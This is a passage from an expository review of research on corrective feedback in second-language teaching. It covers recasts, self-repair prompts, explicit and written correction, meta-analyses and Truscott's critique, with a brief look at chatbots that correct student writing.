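Many students now ask chatbots to correct their writing. Šekrst and Kovačić write in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) that language models typically reformulate a faulty sentence at once, and seldom explain the rule or push the learner to repair the sentence. Their own evidence is limited. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, twenty sentences based on the errors of biotechnical science students, with no further instructions, and it returned corrected sentences without explanations. Nobody has yet counted the forms of correction across a large sample of such conversations the way Lyster and Ranta did for lessons, and newer models may respond differently.

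Models can explain errors when a user asks them to. In the main part of the study, all six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were prompted to identify every error, correct it and explain it. Each model fixed at least 38 of the 39 grammatical errors. They did much worse on five sentences with correct grammar but unscientific wording, such as "heart and blood vessel diseases" for "cardiovascular diseases". The best two models caught 79% of these terms, and the older GPT-4o caught 11%.

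Naming the subject, the lesson topic and the expected style in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 4 to 17 out of 18 terms. But a language teacher wrote that prompt, and a student working alone may not know what to ask for.

A written recast from a chatbot is less ambiguous than a spoken one in a science lesson, because someone who submits a sentence for correction expects changes. The learner can also compare the two versions side by side, but it remains unclear which changes were necessary. For one sentence, GPT-4o alternated between "suggest" and "suggests" when researchers varied its settings. Both forms are defensible, but the output didn't indicate this, so a student who had written the other one could easily conclude that it was wrong.

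### Uptake without learning, and learning without uptake

Observational studies have mostly been small, because someone has to read every line of a transcript and decide what each speaker was doing. Models may soon take over much of this work. In *SLA-LENS*, Tyagi, Kellert and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 label 40 online Spanish lessons containing 21,835 sentences. They checked its labels for one lesson against the judgment of three experts, using F1, a score out of 100% that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 88% at detecting teachers' feedback and 77% at detecting learners' responses to it. In one error, it labelled a teacher's "muy bien" as praise when the teacher was only moving on to the first question of the day.

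Even perfect labels would show only what learners said next. A pupil can repeat a recast without understanding it, and a pupil who says nothing may have noticed the right form and use it correctly the following week. Lyster therefore treats uptake as neither a sign of learning nor a requirement for it.

Shawn Loewen and Jenefer Philp followed up classroom corrections with tests for adults learning English in New Zealand. The learners responded successfully to 83.1% of elicitations and 59.6% of recasts. That gap did not carry over to the later test, where they got 50% of the items right after elicitations and 59.4% after recasts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nobody had tested the learners beforehand, so some of them may have known the right forms all along.

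Research is mixed on whether learners who repeat a recast do better later. Lyster and Mori cite a study by Loewen of adult English classes, in which such repetition was the best predictor of later success, and a laboratory study by Mackey and Philp, which suggests that repetition and later success may be unrelated. Even a reliable link would not prove that repeating the form helps, because a learner who almost knows "went" is more likely both to repeat it after the teacher and to get it right on a test.

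Studies of parents have the same problem. James Morgan, Katherine Bonamo and Lisa Travis found that more recasting went with slower progress in eliminating errors. Recasts might hold children back, or parents might recast most when a child is having trouble. To separate these explanations, researchers have to choose which learners get which corrections.

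## Experiments on spoken correction in language lessons

In a typical experiment, one class gets recasts, another gets a different form of correction, and a third gets none. All three take the same test before the lessons, soon afterwards, and often again some weeks later. The researchers decide which form each class gets, so teachers can't save recasts for particular pupils or errors. But researchers usually assign whole classes, so some of the difference in results between two forms may come from the classes or their teachers.

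### French gender and English possessives

In 2004 Lyster published an experiment on grammatical gender with 179 French immersion pupils aged ten and eleven. English speakers often get gender wrong, although a French noun's ending is a good guide to it. Nouns in "-ette" are feminine, and most nouns in "-eau" are masculine. Three teachers taught patterns like these for about nine hours over five weeks, during lessons in other subjects. One answered gender errors with recasts, one with prompts to self-correct, and one left them uncorrected. A fourth teacher covered the same subjects without teaching the grammar.

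The pupils took two written and two spoken tests after the lessons and again eight weeks later. Ellis, Loewen and Erlam (2006) report the results in *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar*. Pupils who got self-repair prompts beat the fourth teacher's pupils on all eight tests. Those who got recasts did so on five, and those who got the grammar lessons without correction did so on four. Recasts therefore added little to the lessons. The gap between self-repair prompts and no correction was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but the gap between self-repair prompts and recasts was not. Each form of correction had only one teacher, whose skill may account for part of the result.

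Ammar and Spada (2006), in *One Size Fits All?*, compared the same two forms with 64 French-speaking sixth-graders in three intensive English classes near Montreal. All three classes practised "his" and "her" over four weeks. In French the possessive agrees with the thing owned, so "sa mère" can mean either "his mother" or "her mother", and a French speaker may well say "her mother" when talking about a boy's mother. One class got recasts, one got self-repair prompts, and one got no correction.

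All three classes improved, and the two classes that received correction improved most. Self-repair prompts worked better than recasts overall, but only the pupils who were less proficient in English learned significantly more from them. The more proficient pupils learned equally well from both.

That result is surprising if self-repair prompts mainly help learners retrieve what they half know, because weaker pupils should then have needed the recasts more. They may have failed to notice the recasts. The choice of grammar probably matters too. Both experiments tested forms with only two options, so a pupil told that "her" or "le" was wrong could work out that the answer was "his" or "la", and lost little when the prompt withheld it. A learner can't work out "went" in the same way from hearing that "goed" is wrong.

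### A one-word recast and a reminder of the rule

Ellis and colleagues tested recasts on the regular English past tense. They worked with 34 adults, mostly from East Asia, in three classes at a private language school in New Zealand. The learners knew the rule but often failed to use it. Before the lessons, they judged 75% of written past-tense sentences correctly but scored only 30% on a speaking test.

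Two of the classes spent an hour over two days retelling picture stories. In one, the teacher answered "they follow follow follow him" with "Followed." In the other, the teacher answered "He kiss her" with "Kiss—you need past tense." The researchers call this second kind of correction metalinguistic explanation. The teacher repeats the error and adds a grammatical clue but never supplies "kissed", so in this report's terms it is a self-repair prompt. The third class had its normal lessons instead of the storytelling.

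The speaking test was designed to leave learners little time to think about grammar. They heard a statement such as "Everyone liked the movie Star Wars", indicated whether they agreed with it, and then repeated it in correct English. Half of the statements contained an error.

| Class | Before | Next day | 12 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| Past-tense clue | 39% | 50% | 69% |
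| Neither storytelling nor correction | 25% | 32% | 33% |

The classes did not differ significantly on the next day's test after an adjustment for their different starting scores. Twelve days later, the class that had received the clue was significantly ahead of both others. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the clue made learners more aware of the gap between what they said and the correct form, and that this awareness helped them learn to use a rule they could already state. The learners were still attending English lessons, so they would also have had many chances to notice past-tense verbs between the two tests.

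Only some of the verbs in the test had come up in the storytelling. On those verbs, the recast class improved by 33 percentage points between the first test and the last, and the clue class by 30. On the other verbs, the recast class improved by 12 points and the clue class by 31. Both kinds of correction apparently taught the practised verbs, but the clue helped much more with new ones. The scores are noisy, however. The third class improved by 21 points on the verbs from the stories, although it had not done the storytelling.

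More frequent correction cannot explain the clue class's lead, since that class received only 40 corrections and the recast class received 52. The recasts were not especially hard to notice either, because the teacher usually repeated just the corrected verb. But each of these classes had only 12 learners, and the clue class started ahead. The comparison with the third class also does not separate the effect of correction from that of an hour's practice in telling stories.

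### Giving the reason as well

In an experiment published in 2007, Younghee Sheen tested corrections that give the right form and explain it. Eighty adult learners of English with various first languages retold stories, and the corrections targeted their use of "a" and "the". If a learner introduced a fox and then called it "a fox" again, the teacher in the recast group said "the fox". In the explanation group, the teacher said "the fox" and added that the definite article was necessary because the learner had already mentioned the fox. A third group got no correction.

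The learners who heard explanations did significantly better than both other groups on the immediate and delayed tests. Those who heard recasts did not reliably do better than the uncorrected group. Learners with more talent for analysing language gained more from the explanations, but Sheen did not find this pattern for recasts. Robert DeKeyser had reported a similar result in 1993 from a year-long study of Dutch pupils learning French, in which extensive correction produced no overall advantage but helped the more able pupils.

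Unlike the recast, Sheen's explanation states the rule and makes clear that the learner was wrong. Earlier experiments help somewhat to separate these two differences.

Jennifer Leeman worked one at a time with 74 university students of Spanish on adjective-noun agreement. One group heard recasts. Another learned that something was wrong but did not hear the right form. A third got no correction, but Leeman made the adjective endings easier to notice in what the students heard. Only the recast group and the group with more noticeable endings did better than a control group, and they did equally well. Recasts may therefore teach mainly by making the right form prominent, and only telling students that they made a mistake may teach very little. The result seems to conflict with Lyster's, but his pupils had been taught the patterns beforehand, while Leeman's students had received no explanation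 of the grammar and so could do little when told only that an answer was wrong.

Stating the rule matters most for words that the teacher has not corrected. Susanne Carroll taught 100 adult learners of English to form nouns from verbs, such as "help" and "helping" from "help", and gave different groups different kinds of correction. Every kind, including recasts, helped learners with the words it addressed, but only those who heard the rule, or whom Carroll indirectly prompted to reconsider, could extend what they had learned to new words.

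This agrees with the results for new verbs in New Zealand, but learners do not always generalize from explicit feedback. Carroll and colleagues earlier corrected learners on the French noun endings "-age" and "-ment". The corrected learners did better than an uncorrected group on the nouns they had studied, but not on other nouns. No simple rule tells a learner which of the two endings a French noun takes, so there may have been little to generalize.

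### Fifteen classroom experiments together

Most of these experiments are small. Lyster and Saito pooled 15 of them, with 827 learners in total. All 15 took place in classrooms and included a control group that received no correction. The table gives average effect sizes ($d$), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval shows roughly which average effects are compatible with the data.

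| | Compared with uncorrected classes | Compared with the same learners before the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 (0.32–0.74) | 0.70 (0.54–0.86) |
| Self-repair prompts | 0.83 (0.56–1.10) | 1.14 (0.89–1.39) |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57–1.11) | 0.60 (0.23–0.97) |
| All correction | 0.74 (0.58–0.90) | 0.91 (0.76–1.06) |
| No correction | – | 0.39 (0.30–0.48) |

If test scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who got recasts did better than about 70% of uncorrected learners, and the average learner who got self-repair prompts did better than about 80%. The only significant difference between two forms of correction is the advantage of self-repair prompts over recasts in the right-hand column. Prompts also did better than recasts in the left-hand column, but the intervals overlap.

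Six of the seven experiments on recasts also tested self-repair prompts, so the figures for these two forms come largely from the same classrooms. The figures for explicit correction are much harder to compare with the others, because only Sheen's experiment included both explicit correction and recasts. Explicit correction has the highest figure of the three forms in the left-hand column and the lowest in the right-hand column, partly because the left-hand figure draws on six experiments and the right-hand one on only three.

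The uncorrected classes improved by 0.39 between tests. They had lessons too, and may have done better because they had seen the test before. Subtracting their improvement from the 0.91 for corrected classes leaves about 0.5, a medium effect.

The results also varied with the type of test and its timing:

| | Compared with uncorrected classes | Compared with the same learners before the lessons |
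|---|---|---|
| Free speech or writing | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Tasks that require the target form | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Tests within a week | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Tests after two to six weeks | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the experiments, correction helped learners most when they spoke freely and least when they judged sentences, and the difference between the two is significant in the left-hand column. The effect of correction did not fade over the following weeks. If correction produced only superficial knowledge, it should have helped most with judging sentences and least with speaking freely. The results are therefore good evidence against the strongest form of skepticism, although six weeks is a short time in which to learn a language.

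The experiments differed in length as well as in type of test. All three with more than seven hours of lessons included a free test, and long experiments produced larger effects, averaging 1.13, compared with 0.57 for those that lasted one to three hours. Experiments of less than an hour averaged 0.72, so the effect does not simply grow with time.

Age is similarly hard to separate from length of instruction. Younger learners benefited more from correction, and age accounted for 26% of the variation in the effects measured against uncorrected classes. But only two experiments, Lyster's and Ammar and Spada's, involved children, and both were long. Lyster's immersion pupils had nine hours of lessons, while Sheen's adults had 90 minutes. Lyster and Saito think age is the more likely explanation, because earlier research on length of instruction had been inconclusive, but there are too few experiments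 on children to tell which explanation is right.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. Lyster and Saito calculated 43 effect sizes from the 15 experiments, each against a control group, and counted each separately, although results from the same classes are not independent. Two of the 15 publications describe the same New Zealand learners. Lyster and Saito acknowledge these limits and call their results tentative.

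### Larger effects in the laboratory

Other researchers have pooled partly overlapping sets of experiments and found quite different averages. In 2006, Jane Russell and Nina Spada put the overall effect of correction at 1.16. Only 10 of their 15 studies were on spoken correction, and they concluded they had too little data to rank the forms of correction.

In 2007 Alison Mackey and Jaemyung Goo pooled 28 studies of conversation, 20 of which involved spoken correction. They found an effect of 0.71 for correction on immediate tests and 1.09 on later ones. Results from laboratories and classrooms differed a good deal:

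| | Immediate test | Test after a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom studies | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.96 | 1.20 |

The gap is especially relevant to recasts. Mackey and Goo's average for recasts was 0.96, with most of the correction studies behind it done in laboratories, while Lyster and Saito's classroom average was 0.53. Learners tend to recognize recasts more readily in a laboratory, where researchers can also correct the same kind of error more consistently.

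Lyster and Jesús Izquierdo later compared recasts with self-repair prompts for teaching French grammatical gender, this time in a laboratory with university students instead of children in immersion classes. The two forms of correction worked equally well. Both the setting and the learners' age had changed, so the experiment doesn't show which explains the different result, but it is further reason to doubt that recasts are inherently weaker.

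Shaofeng Li's 2010 analysis covers 33 studies, 11 of them doctoral dissertations. Li found a medium overall effect that lasted, and again a larger effect in laboratories than in classrooms. The dissertations showed effects about as large as the published studies did, which is somewhat reassuring about Lyster and Saito's decision to leave out unpublished work. Leaving it out can exaggerate the average effect if disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

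Unlike Lyster and Saito, Li found larger effects for shorter treatments, and found that the effect of implicit correction, which does not openly mark the error, lasted better than that of explicit correction. In the New Zealand study, by contrast, the advantage of the explicit clue appeared only on the later test.

In *The Effectiveness of Explicit Corrective Feedback in the Second Language Classroom*, Miller and Pan (2016) report only a small effect for explicit spoken correction and consider its long-term benefit unconfirmed. By contrast, Lyster and Saito's effect size of 0.84 for explicit correction would be large by Cohen's standards.

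### What researchers have called explicit

Much of this disagreement comes from the labels. Li divides corrections by how openly they mark the error, while Lyster and Saito divide them mainly by whether they supply the right form. The same reply can land in quite different groups:

| Reply | Grouped by openness | Grouped by whether it gives the form |
|---|---|---|
| "Followed." | Implicit | Gives the form (recast) |
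| "Pardon?" | Implicit | Withholds it (self-repair prompt) |
| "Kiss—you need past tense." | Explicit | Withholds it (self-repair prompt) |
| "The fox", with the reason for "the" | Explicit | Gives the form (explicit correction) |

"Pardon?" can therefore count towards both the average for implicit correction, along with recasts, and the average for self-repair prompts, along with reminders of the rule. So Li's finding that the effects of implicit correction last better doesn't mean that the effects of recasts last better than those of self-repair prompts.

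Researchers who classify corrections as implicit or explicit disagree about where to draw the line. Ellis and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier experiments and found that some had counted simply telling learners they were wrong as explicit correction. Elena Rosa and Ronald Leow, in an experiment on Spanish conditionals, told the group they called implicit whether its answers were right or wrong. Their explicit group heard the rule and could try again. One study of "explicit" correction can therefore test a single word of rejection while another tests a short grammar lesson.

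Lyster and Saito's figure for explicit correction, 0.84, has a similar problem. None of the six experiments behind it clearly tested a plain correction such as "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'." Sheen's teachers added a reason. In four others, teachers led learners into an error and then corrected it on the board with a brief explanation. DeKeyser's teacher used various corrections over a whole school year, and the only example in the published study, "How many times?", is closer to a self-repair prompt. The figure is better read as an estimate for explanations that include the right form. How much a plain explicit correction teaches in a classroom remains largely unknown.

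Self-repair prompts also vary in kind. Lyster's experiment used clarification requests, repetitions of the error, elicitations and metalinguistic clues, so we can't tell from its result whether "Pardon?" would have worked as well as a reminder about noun endings. The New Zealand experiment tested only repetition combined with a clue. If most of the benefit comes from the clue, part of the apparent advantage of self-repair over recasts comes from hearing a rule.

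### The grammar that teachers correct

Most experiments target one or two points of grammar, and a kind of correction that works for "his" and "her" may fail for something harder. In *Learning New Grammatical Structures in Task Based Language Learning* (2015), Marrit van de Guchte and colleagues chose two structures that were new to their learners of German, the fairly simple comparative and the harder dative case. Recasts worked better on the comparative than on the dative, while self-repair prompts worked on both. Self-repair prompts can evidently help with recently introduced grammar, though the learners must have met the forms during the lessons.

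Nadia Mifka-Profozic's *Effectiveness of implicit negative feedback in a foreign language classroom* (2014) compared recasts with clarification requests for two French past tenses. Recasts were more effective for the passé composé, and both kinds of correction helped with the imparfait. The passé composé requires an auxiliary verb and a past participle, so a learner can go wrong in several places, and "Pardon?" doesn't show the learner where the mistake is. Clarification requests helped only the less proficient learners. Less proficient learners also gained most from self-repair prompts in Montreal.

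A more recent analysis, *How Selection of a Target Feature Impacts Corrective Feedback* (Schenck, 2022), pools 13 experiments with Chinese learners of English. Schenck concludes that the effect of correction depends heavily on the grammar it addresses. Explicit correction appears to help most with complex grammar. Recasts do better than implicit prompts for self-repair, such as clarification requests, when the grammar is both complex and unlike anything in Mandarin.

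The idea is plausible, but the individual results give it only weak support. Three of the 13 experiments compared recasts with implicit self-repair prompts directly:

| Grammar | Recasts | Implicit self-repair prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular past tense | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| Third-person "-s", as in "she walks" | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Questions and past tense | 0.08 | −0.01 |

Both forms worked well in the first experiment and had no effect in the last, although both experiments included the past tense. Recasts of the third-person "-s" had an effect of 0.11 here but 0.92 in another of the 13 experiments. Grammar cannot explain that difference, because it was the same in both cases. However, the larger effect came from a test in which learners repeated sentences aloud, and the smaller one from free writing.

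Most of the explicit corrections that Schenck pools were written, while the recasts were spoken. A learner can reread a written correction, so the comparison of explicit with implicit correction is partly one of writing with speech. Dividing the 13 experiments by grammar, form and proficiency leaves only one or two for many of the combinations a teacher might want to know about.

### The dispute over recasts

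Goo and Mackey's 2013 defence of recasts begins by criticising how earlier studies measured them. Researchers had often cited low uptake as a weakness of recasts, but a learner can notice a recast without responding to it. This objection is right, so the uptake figures should not count against recasts. The objection does not apply to experiments that test learners later.

Goo and Mackey's criticism of the experiments is more serious. Learners in the self-repair groups often received several types of correction, while those in the recast groups received only one, and the variety might have helped. Self-repair prompts also make learners produce the form again, which is extra practice that a recast doesn't require. And in experiments such as Lyster's, the teachers had already taught the rule. This favors self-repair prompts, which rely on existing knowledge, while recasts lose much of their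 purpose if learners have already seen the right forms. Because of these differences, Goo and Mackey want researchers to stop ranking the types of correction and to use a wider range of methods to study how each one works.

Lyster and Ranta replied that they were arguing for variety, not against recasts. Lyster and Saito had already defended mixing self-repair prompts on the grounds that a teacher can easily use several kinds but would find it hard to use only clarification requests for weeks. An experiment that allows the mixture is therefore closer to real teaching, even if it can't show which kind of prompt matters.

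The New Zealand experiment avoids some of Goo and Mackey's criticism because it compared one type of recast with one type of self-repair prompt, and learners in both groups could repeat the verb. Recasts were still less effective. But the learners already knew the rule, so this experiment, too, tested recasts where they add the least new information. The evidence for preferring self-repair prompts is therefore strongest for forms that pupils have been taught but keep getting wrong. It gives teachers little reason to withhold the answer when the grammar is new to pupils.

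The differences in effort are small by comparison. "Followed" takes one word and "Kiss—you need past tense" takes five, and Ellis and colleagues found that the longer reply interrupted the storytelling only briefly. Most of the teacher's effort goes into noticing the error, so a few extra words are worth adding if the pupil then gets the next verb right as well.

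## Written correction and feedback in other school subjects

Written correction is harder to miss than a spoken recast, but marking a class's essays can take a teacher an evening, while a recast takes a second. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether students learn anything from written correction.

Research on writing mostly compares two forms of correction. In direct correction, a kind of explicit correction, the teacher crosses out "go" and writes "went". In indirect correction, a kind of self-repair prompt, the teacher underlines "go" or adds a code such as "tense", and the student has to find the right form.

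### Truscott's case against grammar correction

Truscott (1996), in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, argued that teachers of second-language writing should stop correcting grammar altogether. The proposal doesn't extend to comments on content, organization or clarity. Reviews of research on students writing in their first language had already found that correction made little or no difference, and Truscott concluded that anyone who recommended it for second-language learners had to show that it worked. Four experiments with such learners suggested that it did not:

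| Experiment | Feedback compared | Accuracy | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semke (1984), learners of German | Comments on content; corrections; both; errors marked for students to fix | No significant difference | Students who got only comments on content wrote more fluently and did better at filling gaps in a text |
| Robb, Ross and Shortreed (1986) | Right forms; codes; highlighting; a count of errors in each line | No significant difference | None reported |
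| Kepner (1991), learners of Spanish | Corrections with short explanations; comments on content | No significant difference | Comments on content led to better content |
| Sheppard (1992) | Codes and meetings about errors; comments and meetings about content | No difference for verbs; the content group was better at marking where sentences end | The corrected group used fewer subordinate clauses than before |

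The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Truscott's later paper, *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, puts the effect size ($d$) of correction in Kepner's experiment at 0.39, in favour of the corrected students. An experiment needs about 100 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a smaller experiment can easily find "no significant difference" even when correction helps.

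The study by Robb and colleagues had no uncorrected group. Truscott treats the students who saw only a count of their errors as uncorrected, arguing that a count tells a student almost nothing. But these students also had to rewrite their essays and look for the errors, and that search may have taught them something.

Truscott also argues that correction does harm by taking up time and affecting students' attitudes. Sheppard thought that the corrected students had begun to avoid complicated sentences for fear of making mistakes, but the two groups in that experiment did not differ significantly in their use of subordinate clauses. One group in Kepner's study wrote better content, but this may show only that students improve at whatever their teachers comment on, so it doesn't show that correction held the other group back.

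Learners acquire some grammatical structures in a fairly fixed order, whatever order their teachers follow, so a correction may come before the learner is ready for it. Correction timed to that order might work where the correction in these experiments failed, but Truscott saw no evidence that it would, and doubted that teachers knew enough about the order to use it.

Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that it was premature to abandon correction. She argued that the experiments differed too much in their students, teaching and methods to support such a sweeping conclusion, and that clear, selective correction might still help some students. Truscott's original paper had treated this variety as a strength of the evidence, because correction had failed with different languages, levels and teaching methods. In a later interview (Mohebbi, 2021, *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*),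 Truscott says that Ferris's reply rested on an unstated assumption about which side had to prove its case.

Finding no benefit across varied experiments is more convincing only if each experiment could have detected one, and some of these probably couldn't. On the evidence available in 1996, teachers had good reason to doubt the value of correcting everything, but much less reason to think they were harming their students.

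Ferris (2010), in *Second Language Writing Research and Written Corrective Feedback in SLA*, suggests that two groups of researchers were also answering different questions. Researchers who study language acquisition ask whether correction helps learners acquire a particular feature, while those who study writing usually ask whether it makes students' texts more effective. A student might learn to use "the" correctly without writing a noticeably better essay.

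### New texts instead of revisions

Early evidence for correction often came from studies in which students revised an essay with the teacher's corrections in front of them. Their second drafts were better than those of students without corrections, which shows that they could use the corrections but not that they learned from them. In 2008, Truscott and Angela Hsu tested whether the improvement carried over to new writing. Students who had received corrections again revised better, but they had no advantage when they wrote something new without help.

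Researchers therefore looked at new texts. John Bitchener and Ute Knoch followed 52 lower-intermediate learners of English in Auckland for ten months. They corrected only two uses of articles, "a" for the first mention of something and "the" for later mentions. One group got the right forms, a second also got a written explanation of the rule, and a third got both plus a spoken explanation. A fourth group got no correction on articles. The learners described pictures in writing before the correction, soon afterwards, and three more times over the following months.

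All three corrected groups used the articles more accurately than the uncorrected group on every later test, and they did equally well. Correcting a few targeted errors can evidently have lasting effects, but here adding an explanation to the right form made no difference. The rule is simple enough that learners may have worked it out from the corrected examples. Younghee Sheen's 2007 experiment on written correction of articles had a different result. Both kinds of correction worked at first, but learners who had also read an explanation did better on the later test than those who had seen only the right forms.

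Truscott objects that such experiments use exercises designed to elicit one simple point of grammar and mostly test students with the same kind of exercise. In 2021 Monika Ekiert and Kristen di Gennaro published a replication of another experiment by Bitchener and Knoch that counted every use of the articles, not only the two uses the teachers had corrected. Accuracy improved on those two, but the correction may have made other uses worse. A learner who has had several missing articles corrected could start putting "the" where English needs no article, and a test of only the corrected uses would miss the new errors.

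Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012), in *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing*, tested the correction of every error. Their 268 pupils attended secondary schools in the Netherlands, and most came from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese families but had lived in the country from a young age. After a short biology lesson, each pupil wrote a text on a related topic. A week later, pupils in each class did one of four things, chosen at random:

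- revised the text using the right form for every error
- revised it using codes that marked every error
- revised it without any correction
- wrote another text instead

All the pupils wrote new texts one week and four weeks later. Both corrected groups had become more accurate than both uncorrected groups. The researchers assigned pupils to groups individually within each class, so a better teacher or a stronger class can't explain the difference, as it could in many of the experiments on spoken correction.

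The experiment's results also count against several of Truscott's claims. Direct correction improved grammar in the new texts, whereas Truscott had suggested that correction might help only with other kinds of error. Pupils who received corrections did not simplify their sentences or use a narrower vocabulary. Working with corrections improved accuracy more than writing an extra text did, but this comparison counts only the pupils' time. It leaves out the work of marking every error, which only the corrected texts required.

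Pupils' grammar in new writing improved only when they were given the right forms. Codes worked best for other errors, such as a badly chosen word, perhaps because pupils were more likely to know a better word than the right ending. Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) report in *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, that the codes produced the larger gains after four weeks, so their effect may last longer. They also caution that these pupils heard and read Dutch all day, so pupils who meet a language only in class might gain less.

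### Pooled results for written correction

In *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy*, Kang and Han (2015) pooled 21 studies and found an average effect of 0.54, somewhat below the 0.74 that Lyster and Saito found for spoken correction in classrooms. Direct correction and correction of a few chosen errors had larger effects than the alternatives, but the differences could be due to chance.

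*Efficacy of written corrective feedback in writing instruction* (Lim, 2020) pooled 35 studies and again found a moderate effect. Direct correction again had a larger effect than indirect correction, but the difference was not significant. Of the ten other factors Lim examined, students' proficiency influenced the results most.

Truscott's own pooled analysis, published in 2007, estimated a very small harmful effect of −0.155. It includes only experiments that tested whether students could use the language correctly for practical purposes, such as expressing their own ideas, and so leaves out gap-filling exercises and tests aimed at a single rule. That criterion is sensible, but only five experiments comparing corrected with uncorrected students met it. The effects Truscott lists for individual experiments of this kind range from 0.39 in Kepner's to −0.94 on one of Sheppard's measures. With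 so few experiments and such varied results, the average is very imprecise.

Truscott's criticism of other analyses is more persuasive. Russell and Spada's average effect of 1.16 includes three studies that measured revision or error-spotting rather than learning, with effects of 1.25, 1.98 and 2.18. It also includes an effect of 0.74 from an experiment by Lucy Fazio, which Truscott says should have been −0.74 because the corrected pupils did worse. If Russell and Spada gave all 15 studies equal weight, removing the three and reversing the sign of Fazio's result would still leave an average of about 0.9, though Truscott also thinks many of the other experiments were too artificial.

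In both Kang and Han's analysis of written correction and Li's of spoken correction, the effect was smaller the more correction students received and the longer it lasted, which is awkward for people who favour correction. In Mohebbi's interview, Truscott remarks that teachers who took this evidence at face value should correct one assignment and then never correct again. His own explanation is that brief experiments are artificial, while longer ones resemble real teaching, where correction fails.

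Another possible explanation for the pattern is that brief experiments usually correct one simple rule and test that rule, so any improvement is easy to detect. Longer ones tend to correct everything and count every error, so a real improvement in a few forms can be hard to detect in the total. The pattern also does not hold everywhere, since Lyster and Saito found the largest effects of spoken correction in the longest experiments.

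The two explanations lead to different advice. If longer correction fails because it covers too many kinds of error, teachers should concentrate on a few. An earlier pooled analysis by Kao and Wible, which Truscott describes, supports this. It found effects of about 0.8 for correcting chosen errors and negligible effects for correcting everything. But the experiments on chosen errors also used the narrow tests that Truscott criticizes. Van Beuningen and colleagues' pupils improved after correction of all their errors, but they received it only once.

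### Feedback that lowers performance

Truscott saw no basis for applying research on feedback in other subjects to the teaching of writing. Much of that research concerned programmed learning, in which students work through a fixed series of questions and find out after each one whether they were right. But research outside language teaching is far more extensive, and it includes the best evidence that feedback can do harm.

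Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 effects of telling people how well they had done a task, based on 23,663 observations. The tasks included tests of memory, knowledge and physical skill. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but 38% of the effects were negative. Kluger and DeNisi calculated that chance variation in small experiments could not account for this many negative effects. Whether the feedback was good or bad news did not account for them either.

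Kluger and DeNisi attribute the negative effects of feedback to where it directs a person's attention. People compare their performance with a standard and try to close any gap they notice, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time. Feedback may draw attention to the details of how to do the task, to the task as a whole, or to the self. A pupil who reads "carry the 1" thinks about the sum, while one who reads "you're better than this" may think about being a disappointment and have less attention left for arithmetic. Kluger and DeNisi therefore predict that feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention away from the task and towards the self.

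Their data fit this account reasonably well. Feedback was less effective when it contained praise or threatened self-esteem, and more effective when it included the correct solution. But these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in other ways, and few of them measured what people were thinking about. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary.

Sheppard's students may have written simpler sentences because they took a page of error codes as a judgment of themselves. The pupils studied by Van Beuningen and colleagues did not simplify their writing, but strangers marked their work, and only once. A term of corrections from their own teacher might have felt more personal.

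### Verdicts, answers and explanations

Fabienne van der Kleij, Remco Feskens and Theo Eggen (2015) pooled 70 effects from 40 studies in which a computer gave students feedback on their answers. They compared three kinds:

| Feedback | What the student learns | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the answer was right | 0.05 |
| Correct answer | What the right answer was | 0.32 |
| Elaborated feedback | More than the answer, such as an explanation or a hint | 0.49 |

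Students learned almost nothing from a bare verdict of right or wrong. If a student has no idea which of four options is right, the correct answer carries 2 bits of information by the measure in the section on theory, and a verdict carries 0.8 on average. Verdicts therefore did even worse than we would expect from the number of bits alone. One reason may be that a student who learns only that "B" was wrong still has to work out which of the other three options is right, and many students probably move on to the next question instead.

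The advantage of elaborated feedback was greatest for what van der Kleij and colleagues call higher-order learning, in which students apply what they know to something new. But elaborated feedback is a very broad category. It covers both hints that make students try again and explanations that give them the answer, which language researchers treat as opposites. Effects were also larger in mathematics than in languages, so the averages may overstate what the same feedback would achieve in a grammar exercise.

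Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie (2020) pooled 994 effects from 435 studies, with more than 61,000 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.48. They sorted feedback by how much information it contained. Rewards and punishments, which contain the least, averaged 0.24. Feedback on whether the work was right, or on how to correct it, averaged 0.46. Feedback that also covered how students had approached the task, and sometimes how they could monitor their own work, averaged 0.99.

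The last figure doesn't mean that a teacher who adds more information will double the effect, because the averages come from different studies with different pupils, tasks and tests, and a programme with such detailed feedback may improve the teaching in other ways too. The results also varied so much that Wisniewski and colleagues decline to treat feedback as a single kind of teaching. Finding out what an explanation adds requires an experiment that gives some students the correct answer and others the same answer with a reason.

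### Explanations and new questions

Surprisingly, explanations usually worked no better than correct answers in earlier experiments of that kind. Andrew Butler, Namrata Godbole and Elizabeth Marsh (2013) noticed that most of these experiments had repeated the original questions in the final test. A student can answer a repeated question by remembering the answer, without understanding it.

A teacher might ask why people put salt on icy roads. The correct answer is that salt lowers the freezing point of water. An explanation might add that dissolved particles interfere with water molecules forming ice. A student who remembers only the answer can repeat it a week later. The explanation becomes useful when the next question is whether sugar would also melt ice, since sugar dissolves too.

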